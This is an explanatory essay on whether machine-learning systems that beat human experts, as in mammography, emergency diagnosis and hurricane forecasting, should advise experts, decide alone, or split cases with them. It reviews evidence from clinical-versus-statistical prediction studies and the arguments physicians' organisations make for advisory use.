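# Should AI systems that outperform human experts be used as their assistants?

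## The tasks, the ways of using a machine, and how they are compared

Machine learning programs work out their own rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They now make fewer errors than trained experts on a growing number of narrow tasks, in fields including medicine and weather forecasting. The usual proposal is to have the program advise the expert, who still makes the decision. Researchers disagree about whether that is the best use of a program that outperforms the person it advises.

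*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that radiologists at 18 sites used for breast screening from August 2022 to April 2023. Beside each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the radiologist's monitor showed a small box with a result for each breast. Green meant the model's score for cancer was below a set threshold. If the model provided no useful information, the result was gray. The radiologist then decided whether to call the woman back for more imaging.

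Now suppose that such a model has made fewer mistakes than this radiologist over thousands of past mammograms. The box is green, but she notices a faint shadow that worries her. She could call the woman back on her own judgement, or she could accept the model's result. The hospital could also have chosen not to send her mammograms with a green box, or it could have refused to install a model whose workings nobody can follow.

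### Many cases, many variables, no simple sum

Statisticians write *n* for the number of cases in a dataset and *p* for the number of variables that describe each case. A task is data-heavy when *n* is large and high-dimensional when *p* is large. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues, 2023) says *p* in such work ranges from several dozen to millions. Mammograms are at the top of that range or beyond it. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography* (Jeon, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single image often exceeds 12 megapixels and that an exam typically has four images, so one exam can contain nearly 50 million numbers. Almost all of them are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Many lesions fill less than 5% of the image, and nobody knows beforehand where they are.

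The simplest way to turn many variables into one judgement is a weighted sum, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds the results. This assumes that a one-unit change in a variable always changes the answer by the same amount, whatever the variable's own level and whatever the values of the others. The first assumption fails for body temperature, because 35°C and 40°C are both bad signs while 37°C is not, and no single weight can express that. The second fails for the pixels of a mammogram. One white speck means little, but a tight cluster can be a reason for a biopsy, so the brightness of one pixel matters only in combination with its neighbours. Both kinds of relation are called nonlinear. *Introduction to supervised machine learning in clinical epidemiology* (Ono and Goto, 2022) explains that machine learning is particularly powerful when a very large number of variables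 interact and are related to the outcome nonlinearly. These are also the conditions under which a person can no longer keep track of all the combinations.

These models mostly learn from past cases labelled with the correct answer. Park and colleagues trained the first version of their model on 496,832 exams and a later version on 768,493. They used pathology reports to label each breast as positive for cancer if a biopsy within 120 days of the exam confirmed it, and negative if no pathology report in that time recorded any finding.

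Training then works roughly as follows. The model is a very long formula with many adjustable weights, which takes in the pixels and returns a number between 0 and 1. The training program compares that number with the label and computes a penalty, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a breast with cancer, the penalty is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an output of 0.1, so a confident error gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. The program works backwards through the formula to find how much each weight contributed to the penalty, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many thousands of times with more examples. Nobody has to write down what a tumour looks like, though here 52 radiologists helped by drawing boxes around lesions they could see.

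A formula with that many weights can fit the quirks of its training examples and then fail on new ones. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and use them only to measure performance; Park and colleagues set aside 19,684 screening exams for the first version. A model's answer is always judged against the label, which can itself be wrong. If a cancer was found on day 150, the mammogram would be labeled negative even though it may well have shown the cancer. The team checked its test cases for this problem but not its training cases.

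### Who makes the decision

In advisory use, the machine supplies a prediction or a recommendation and a human expert makes the decision. The green and gray boxes are an example of fairly limited advice, since they showed the radiologist neither a score nor a location. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes more detailed advice for CT scans of the head. The software flags suspected bleeding and other acute findings, marks where they are, and recommends which scans to read first. The radiologist keeps authority over the interpretation and the signed report. This use is not purely advisory if the hospital lets the software reorder the queue, because the new order takes effect without anyone approving it.

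In autonomous use, the machine's output takes effect without an expert approving the individual case. People still choose the model, set its threshold and audit its record, but for the patient at hand the machine makes the decision. The word needs some care, because official usage is broader. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that describe medical services in the United States, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts autonomous software into three levels:

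| AMA level | What the software does | What the physician must do | Use, as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or a treatment | Implement or reject it | Advisory |
| II | Prepares an action and gives a chance to stop it | Object in time, or the action goes ahead | Autonomous |
| III | Starts the action by itself | Oversee, and intervene to halt it | Autonomous |

The difference between levels I and II is that when the physician does nothing, the machine's choice takes effect at level II, but nothing happens at level I.

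In the remaining arrangement, case allocation, a rule sends each case to either the machine or the expert, which then decides it alone. The physician Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar have proposed a version for radiology, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. An AI system might clear the normal scans alone and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. In their model, the AI and the radiologist also handle some cases together, and for those the arrangement is advisory again. Whoever writes the rule decides which patients a human will ever look at.

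In practice, AI has so far been used close to the advisory end. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) discusses two breast-screening trials in which AI took over part of the human reading while a radiologist remained accountable throughout. Large-scale autonomous reporting of scans is still mostly a proposal.

### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of cases that a reader, human or machine, gets right. It is easy to understand but nearly useless for rare conditions. Park and colleagues' test set contained 39,368 breasts, of which 128 had cancer. Labelling every breast healthy would be 99.7% accurate but would miss every cancer.

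Two other measures separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity who examined those 39,368 breasts would find about 115 of the 128 cancers, miss 13, and raise some 3,900 false alarms. The reader's accuracy would be 90%, well below that of the worthless rule.

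Most models return a score and not a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. (Researchers who want to judge a model apart from any threshold often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.)

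The choice of threshold is a judgement about harms, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show with a model for ovarian tumours. Let *t* be the probability of cancer at which a surgeon is indifferent between advanced and conservative surgery. At that point the expected benefit of advanced surgery equals its expected harm:

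*t* × (benefit if the tumour is malignant) = (1 − *t*) × (harm if it is benign)

A threshold of 10%, which specialists often recommend for this model, implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of operating needlessly on a benign one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% the surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% she accepts three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. Two surgeons could therefore agree on every probability and still treat the same patient differently. Each surgeon can apply her own threshold under advisory use, whereas under autonomous use whoever configured the machine sets the threshold for all of them.

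### Better than the expert, or better than both

Comparing an expert with a machine takes two numbers, and judging whether they should work together takes a third, the performance of the pair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways in which the pair can succeed. Augmentation means that expert and machine together do better than the expert alone. Synergy means that they do better than either of them alone, so the pair has to beat the better of the two. (The AMA also has a class of software that it calls "augmentative", but that label describes the kind of output a program produces, and has nothing to do with how well a team performs.)

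Augmentation can occur without synergy. In an invented example, a radiologist working alone gets 820 of 1,000 scans right, each with or without a tumour, and the machine alone gets 900 right. She then reads the scans with the machine's answer in front of her. She keeps her answer where the two agree and sometimes overrides the machine where they differ.

| Who is right alone | Scans | What the radiologist does | Correct in the end |
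|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 760 | Keeps the shared answer | 760 |
| Only the machine | 140 | Accepts 90, overrides 50 | 90 |
| Only the radiologist | 60 | Accepts 20, overrides 40 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 890 |

Together, the radiologist and the machine give 890 correct answers, 70 more than the radiologist alone and 10 fewer than the machine alone. A hospital that only compared her work before and after it installed the software would report a clear success. It would also have to test the machine by itself to find that her participation reduced the number of correct readings by ten.

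The loss arose because she overrode the machine 90 times and was right in 40 of those cases but wrong in 50. When there are only two possible answers and she never changes an answer she and the machine agree on, the pair beats the machine exactly when her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones, whatever her overall accuracy. A weaker reader who rarely overrides the machine, and is usually right when she does, can therefore achieve synergy where a stronger reader who overrides it freely may not.

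Studies measure performance in different units (percentage correct, minutes, size of error), so reviewers need a common scale to pool them. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, a standardised effect size. It is the team's average performance minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction because the raw ratio overestimates the effect in small samples. If doctors with a machine average 84% correct, doctors without it average 80%, and individual doctors typically differ from their group's average by 8 points, then *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means that the team did worse than the baseline. The result depends on which baseline the researchers chose, so the invented radiologist using the machine would get a positive *g* compared with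 working alone, but a negative one compared with the machine alone.

Synergy seems the natural standard, since without it one could use the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues still see a place for augmentation where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that average accuracy can hide rare errors with very serious consequences, for instance in radiology or bail decisions, and that a human who prevents some of these errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls.

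*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises further doubts about synergy, which it calls complementarity. Synergy is a relative measure, so two poor readers achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Nobody can compute it until the true answers are known, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to override the green box in front of her. It also leaves out the time and effort that cooperation takes, whether errors fall more on one group of patients than another, and who is accountable for them.

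### Four views and what divides them

Defenders of advisory use want the expert to decide with the machine's advice, because she may know things about the patient that the machine was not given and because she can be held accountable. Others would let the machine decide alone wherever it is better, because they think overrides by a weaker judge do more harm than good. A third group, which includes Rajpurkar and Topol, would divide the cases between the expert and the machine so that neither has to second-guess the other. A fourth group would replace opaque models, whose path from input to output a person cannot follow, with interpretable models, which are simple enough in form to follow, in high-stakes decisions.

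Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does a machine that outperforms experts on test cases still do so in daily practice, where patients and equipment differ? Does the expert's final say improve on the machine's advice, or does it have the same effect as the invented radiologist's? Can experts catch the machine's errors, and will they still be able to after years of relying on it? Evidence can answer these questions, at least for individual tasks. Who should answer for the decision is largely a question of values. A person could accept every factual claim in the machine's favor and still hold that a human must answer for a cancer diagnosis or a prison sentence.

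## Why machine learning outperforms experts on these tasks, and where it does not

All four views assume that machines make fewer errors than experts on some tasks. The usual explanation is that human judgement is limited and that models can draw on large amounts of data. Both points are sound, but the oldest evidence for the machine's advantage has little to do with model complexity, which adds almost nothing on some tasks.

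### What holds experts back

People can combine only a few variables at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. Accuracy and speed fell when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better than chance. Experts partly escape this limit by learning to recognise whole patterns, as a radiologist recognises a cluster of white specks without counting them. But they learn these patterns from practice, which helps much less if they never find out which of their judgments were wrong.

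Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that experts develop trustworthy intuitions only where the world is regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a radiologist who clears a mammogram may never hear about the cancer that another hospital finds a year later. A machine learning model gets a label with every exam it trains on, and it trains on far more exams than a radiologist reads. Park and colleagues trained the later version of their breast-screening model on as many exams as a radiologist reading 10,000 a year would see in 77 years.

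Experts also apply their own rules unevenly. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists who judged the same chest X-ray on two occasions contradicted themselves 20% of the time. If an image is either normal or abnormal, one of two contradictory readings must be wrong, so at least 10% of all those readings were errors, whatever the truth about each patient. A fixed formula gives the same output every time it gets the same input. (Language models are a partial exception, since they usually pick their words with some randomness.)

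### An outcome that neither marker predicts

A model can also use relations that people would have trouble finding. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two blood markers, A and B. Each marker occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other.

| Marker A | Marker B | Share of patients | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25% | No |
| Yes | No | 25% | Yes |
| No | Yes | 25% | Yes |
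| Yes | Yes | 25% | No |

Half of the patients with marker A have the disease, and so do half of the patients without the marker. The same is true of marker B. A doctor who checked the markers one at a time would discard both, although together they determine whether a patient has the disease.

A weighted sum cannot solve the problem either. Such a rule would give marker A the weight *a* and marker B the weight *b*, and diagnose the disease when the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. Patients with neither marker score 0 and are healthy, so *t* must be at least 0. Patients with only one marker are ill, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the rule wrongly diagnoses the disease in everyone with both markers. The best such rule gets three of the four groups right. Ordinary regression, which picks the weights that minimise the average squared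 error, would set both weights to zero and predict a 50% risk for every patient.

A neural network, the type of model behind most image readers and language models, needs only one extra step. It adds up the markers, which gives 0, 1 or 2. An intermediate unit then returns the amount by which that sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it does not. The output is the sum minus twice the unit's value, which is 1 for patients with exactly one marker and 0 for patients with none or both. The training program can find the numbers used in this calculation by adjusting weights, so nobody has to supply them.

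A statistician could get the same result by adding the product of A and B to her formula, if she knew which variables to multiply. With two markers there is only one pair to try, but with 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. Trying them all would also produce many false discoveries. If none of the 4,950 pairs had a real effect, a test with the customary 5% error rate would still flag about 248. Separating the real combinations from the accidental ones takes a lot of cases, so the argument is strongest for tasks with many cases as well as many variables.

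Few real diseases are like the invented one. Usually most of the relevant variables carry some information on their own, so a weighted sum of them can achieve much of the possible accuracy.

### Simple formulas were already ahead

Psychologists knew that formulas could beat experts decades before anyone trained a large neural network. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. A clinician can weigh the information in her head, or a clerk can put it through a formula or look it up in a table. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and violation of parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

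*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They did substantially better in just under half of the studies, about equally well in roughly as many, and substantially worse in eight. Other ways of analysing the same studies lowered the share in which formulas did substantially better to 33% and raised the share in which clinicians did to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

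Some of the measured differences between models and clinicians may come from how cautious each was rather than how well each could tell the sick from the healthy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between prediction rules and clinical judgement probably result from different thresholds for calling a patient positive.

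The early formulas were mostly weighted sums or something simpler, so they cannot have succeeded by finding interactions between variables. They succeeded partly because they were consistent. *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had decided from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum that imitated their judgements as closely as possible. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) compares the results with those of other formulas, using correlations with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

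| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The psychologists | 0.28 |
| Formulas that imitated the psychologists | 0.31 |
| A sum with equal weights | 0.34 |
| A sum with weights fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models that imitated the psychologists used no knowledge beyond what each psychologist already used, but did slightly better because they applied the same policy consistently. In another of Dawes's examples, where students predicted other students' grades, imitation alone raised the correlation with actual grades from 0.33 to 0.50. In Goldberg's study, a simple weighted sum fitted to actual diagnoses improved on the psychologists more than imitation did, because its weights were based on feedback.

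Weighted sums do much worse on images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared ways of reading handwritten digits from small images. Weighted sums of the pixels misread 12% of the test images, whereas a neural network with several layers misread just under 1%. A personality-test score, unlike a pixel, means something by itself. A hospital deciding whether it needs a complex model learns more from whether each of its measurements means something by itself than from the size of its database.

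### Doctors against language models

Recent comparisons cover diagnosis in general rather than narrow predictions. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the possible diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or the system can ask questions and order tests, and must eventually commit to one diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file lacks a test result, this model makes up one that fits the rest of the case, so that a missing result gives no hint about the diagnosis. A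 third model compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

The hard part of the test consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of them right. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

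The references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, which suggests that the physicians lacked much more than facts they could look up. The journal's cases favour the machine in one respect, because a generalist would normally refer such patients to specialists, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. The 33-point lead on ordinary emergency cases is therefore more informative. All the patients were simulated, so the results may not predict performance with real ones.

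Most of the system's accuracy seems to come from the underlying language model rather than the panel. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy with a plain prompt, while a panel built on o3 reached 79.9%. The panel mainly saved money, with tests and visits costing an estimated $2,397 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians on the records of 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which ones came from the AI. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

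| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was ahead at every stage, but at admission its lead over the first physician was two patients, and only the differences at the first two stages were statistically significant. The scoring was also rather rough, since the two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

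The model's lead shrank at admission, when the record was fullest. If the model led only because it was better at combining many variables, its lead should have grown as information accumulated. Breadth of knowledge may explain the pattern better, although the experiment did not test this. When there are few clues, many diseases remain possible, and a model trained on a large part of the medical literature can list more of the plausible ones than a physician who has met only some of them. Results on rare diseases are consistent with this explanation. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* describes a comparison on 163 difficult cases between five experienced doctors and DeepRare, a system that uses symptoms and DNA data.

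Brodeur and colleagues also compared language models with 553 clinicians who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models'. But in another experiment, on 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1 did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that are dangerous to overlook than physicians did. In an emergency department, catching those diagnoses may matter more than the average score.

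OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. Doctors' performance has hardly changed since then, so the table probably understates the current gap on this task.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between machine learning and experts than medicine does, because every forecast can be checked within days, mostly against instrument readings. It is also a severe test, because machine learning is compared with a physical model that meteorologists have improved for decades, and with human forecasters who work from that model's output.

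A physical weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI model starts from the same kind of estimate but has learned from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how one state leads to the next. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast, which handles more than 80 variables at each of about a million points on the globe, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physical system, the leading one of its kind. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time tested.

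Forecasting agencies have since adopted the method. The European centre began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025. Both kept their physical models running alongside the new ones. The American agency reported that its first AI model improved forecasts of tropical storms' paths but was worse at forecasting their strength. It also found that a combined set of AI and physical forecasts beat either kind alone on most measures.

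Machine learning has also beaten human hurricane forecasters. In November 2025, Eric Berger reported in Ars Technica on a preliminary comparison for that year's Atlantic hurricane season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. Google DeepMind's hurricane model misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles five days ahead, compared with 360 for the main American physical model. Its tracks were also more accurate than the official forecasts of the National Hurricane Center, whose experts study many models before issuing one. One season with 13 named storms is a small sample, but hurricane forecasters get excellent feedback, and Kahneman and Klein would expect human judgement to be at its best in such conditions.

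AI weather models are weakest at events that go beyond their training data. In *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the European centre's physical model did better than several leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. A model that learned from past weather has no examples of a temperature never before measured in a place, but the equations of physics still apply.

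### Where complexity adds little

Rich data do not guarantee good predictions. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes for scoring, and 160 teams submitted predictions, many from complex machine learning models.

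The score was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than a simple regression the organisers had fitted with four variables: the mother's race, her education, her marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

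Two problems probably explain the poor predictions. There were three times as many variables as families, which is far too few cases to tell real combinations from accidental ones. The survey also stopped at age nine, so it could not record later events, such as an illness, a new teacher or a parent's job loss at 12, and no model can extract information that the data do not contain. The contest did not include human experts, so it gives no reason to think that a social worker would have predicted better. It does show that a complex model can predict barely better than a one-line formula.

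The data used in medical prediction are often more like the Fragile Families data than like a mammogram. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. Machine learning performed better in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, where flaws in the study design may have inflated its results. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate variables. The findings therefore apply mainly to the tables of age, blood pressure and laboratory results that many hospitals use to predict risk, and much less to scans or free text. They are also relevant to the dispute over whether accuracy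 requires an opaque model.

A different problem arises when the label is an expert's opinion. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. An answer counted as correct if it matched the urgency level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned the patient on arrival. The best models matched it in 61.7% of cases, but the study cannot establish who was right in the other 38.3%. Because every disagreement counted as the model's error, even a flawless model would have scored below 100% if the physicians ever made a mistake, and no model could have outperformed them.

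Researchers can reduce the errors in expert labels by using the majority opinion of a panel. A model trained on those labels can outperform an individual expert, but not the panel. A better solution is a label that does not depend on opinion, such as a biopsy result or a death within 30 days. Hospital admission does not qualify, because it depends on a physician's decision. Some questions, such as how much pain justifies a risky operation, may have no answer that is independent of opinion.

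The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, on a defined task with given inputs and a measurable answer, the machine makes fewer errors than the experts who took the same test. Predicting a storm's position five days ahead is such a task, and it is nearly everything one wants from a track forecast. Such tasks make up much less of an emergency physician's work. In the preprint of the Boston study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed superhuman performance in medical diagnosis and management reasoning generally. The version in *Science* has a more modest title and describes the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. In it, they acknowledge that decisions in an emergency department often depend less on naming the disease than on who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send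 the patient. The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro similarly notes, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the model produced second opinions from text and did not examine patients, coordinate a team or manage anyone's care.

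## The view that experts should decide with the machine's advice

Even if a machine made every diagnosis, people would still have to do most of the other work Carneiro mentions. Defenders of advisory use want experts to keep diagnosing and choosing treatments as well, with the machine as an aid. This is the official position of the leading American doctors' organisations.

The American Medical Association (AMA) regularly calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that it should assist physicians' judgement rather than replace it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, likewise wants AI to "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework the AMA published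 in August, takes the same position without using the word "augmented". It says that physicians' tasks will change but their responsibilities, including clinical judgement, will not. Clinical judgement includes balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals".

Both associations represent the profession whose role is at stake. The AMA released its framework with the Digital Medicine Society. The first objective on the society's agenda for a session in May was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" (Digital Medicine Society, 2026), so the organisers assumed that such responsibilities exist. The associations may still be right, but their endorsement adds little to the arguments.

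Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is a more informative advocate of this view because he concedes so much to the other side. In his book *A Giant Leap* (2026), he predicts that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and two co-authors disputed this in a *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). In an August reply called "On Straw Men and Doormen", Wachter agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when it gets "a curated set of facts", and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. His case for advisory use therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on doctors' average accuracy on prepared cases.

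### Facts that the machine lacks

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured formulas, also gave the standard example of when to ignore one. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An acquaintance knows that the professor has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. A physician may similarly know that a patient stopped taking a drug because she could not afford it.

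Wachter argues that in a prepared case somebody has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas real patients "usually don't know what elements of a case are important". He cites an Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them to it than when it was given the written cases.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in September in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which Wachter published on his site. They point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. One reported the worst headache of the patient's life, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, as a "bad headache". Someone who had the headache would probably have described it better.

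They also cite evidence that AI can interview patients well. In one comparison, AMIE, a conversational system from Google, and doctors both questioned patient actors. Specialist physicians rated AMIE favourably on drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases and the doctors in 50%. For medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%. But the interviews took place by text chat, which doctors seldom use and which kept them from seeing or hearing the patient.

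A study of 461 real visits is harder for Wachter to answer. An AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations, and still made worse recommendations on average. These physicians had every opportunity to add what the AI had missed. (Access does not prove that they read the recommendations, so the study is better evidence about what physicians know than about how they use advice.)

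The argument holds only if experts can tell a broken leg from a fact that merely seems important. Suppose there are two possible answers and the machine is right in 90% of similar cases, so the odds are nine to one in its favour. A new fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a vague feeling that something is off usually does not. The fact must also be hard to give to the machine. If the hospital can add a question about whether patients can afford their drugs, it no longer needs a physician to correct for the omission.

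Wachter expects AI to learn eventually to build an accurate picture of a messy real case, so on his own view this argument will weaken with time.

### Rare and severe errors

The AMA also expects physicians to "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients". Such interventions can be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy. The hypothetical radiologist in the first section overrode the machine rightly 40 times and wrongly 50 times, which is a net loss if all errors are equally bad. But suppose one of the 40 errors she corrected would have done *H* times as much harm as each of the other 39 and each of her own 50. Her overrides then prevented 39 + *H* units of harm and caused 50, so they did more good than harm if *H* exceeds 11. A missed aggressive cancer could easily be more than 11 times as bad as a needless recall.

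John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, appealed to a similar fear when he spoke to Owens (2026) for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, and said he did not think so. Many people would agree, but their reluctance does not show whether the doctor or the language model would miss more heart attacks.

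The case for letting experts decide depends on whether the machine's worst errors look wrong to them. An expert would notice a tenfold overdose but might miss a plausible diagnosis of the wrong disease. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises an experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline.

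Experts must also stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a doctor responsible for catching the AI's error when it was right the last 20 times and the doctor has learned to trust it. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, a doctor will see 20 sound answers in a row 98% of the time. The doctor's trust is reasonable, but it makes her likely to miss the error.

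The argument is stronger when only the patient could otherwise check the machine. Wachter told Axios' *Future of Health Care* that most people who use AI for medical advice lack the expertise to spot its mistakes. A doctor who catches only some of the severe errors may still catch far more than most patients would.

### Aims that an accuracy score leaves out

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the best values-based argument for this view in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing written cases. But once the diagnosis is known, someone still has to decide which risks the patient should take, and that question may have no correct answer. For instance, clinical trials might measure how long patients survive, but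 a patient with advanced cancer might prefer three months at home to six in hospital. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone must be accountable for that decision.

They also argue that people make better decisions when they have to answer for them. A clinician who will be held to account weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and if she expects to see the patient again, she considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. This is plausible, but fear of blame can also lead doctors to order tests that protect them more than they help the patient.

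Treatment decisions clearly involve values. The clinicians in Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian tumour example chose very different thresholds for advanced surgery, and data on tumours could not show which of them was right. The values that should count, though, are mainly the patient's. Giving the doctor the final say is justified only if she is better than a machine at finding out what the patient wants, and acts on that instead of on her own preferences. But the wide range of thresholds suggests that a woman's treatment could depend on which surgeon she sees.

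Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician truly owns a decision "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. By this standard, a doctor who signs dozens of machine-written treatment plans an hour would not own those decisions.

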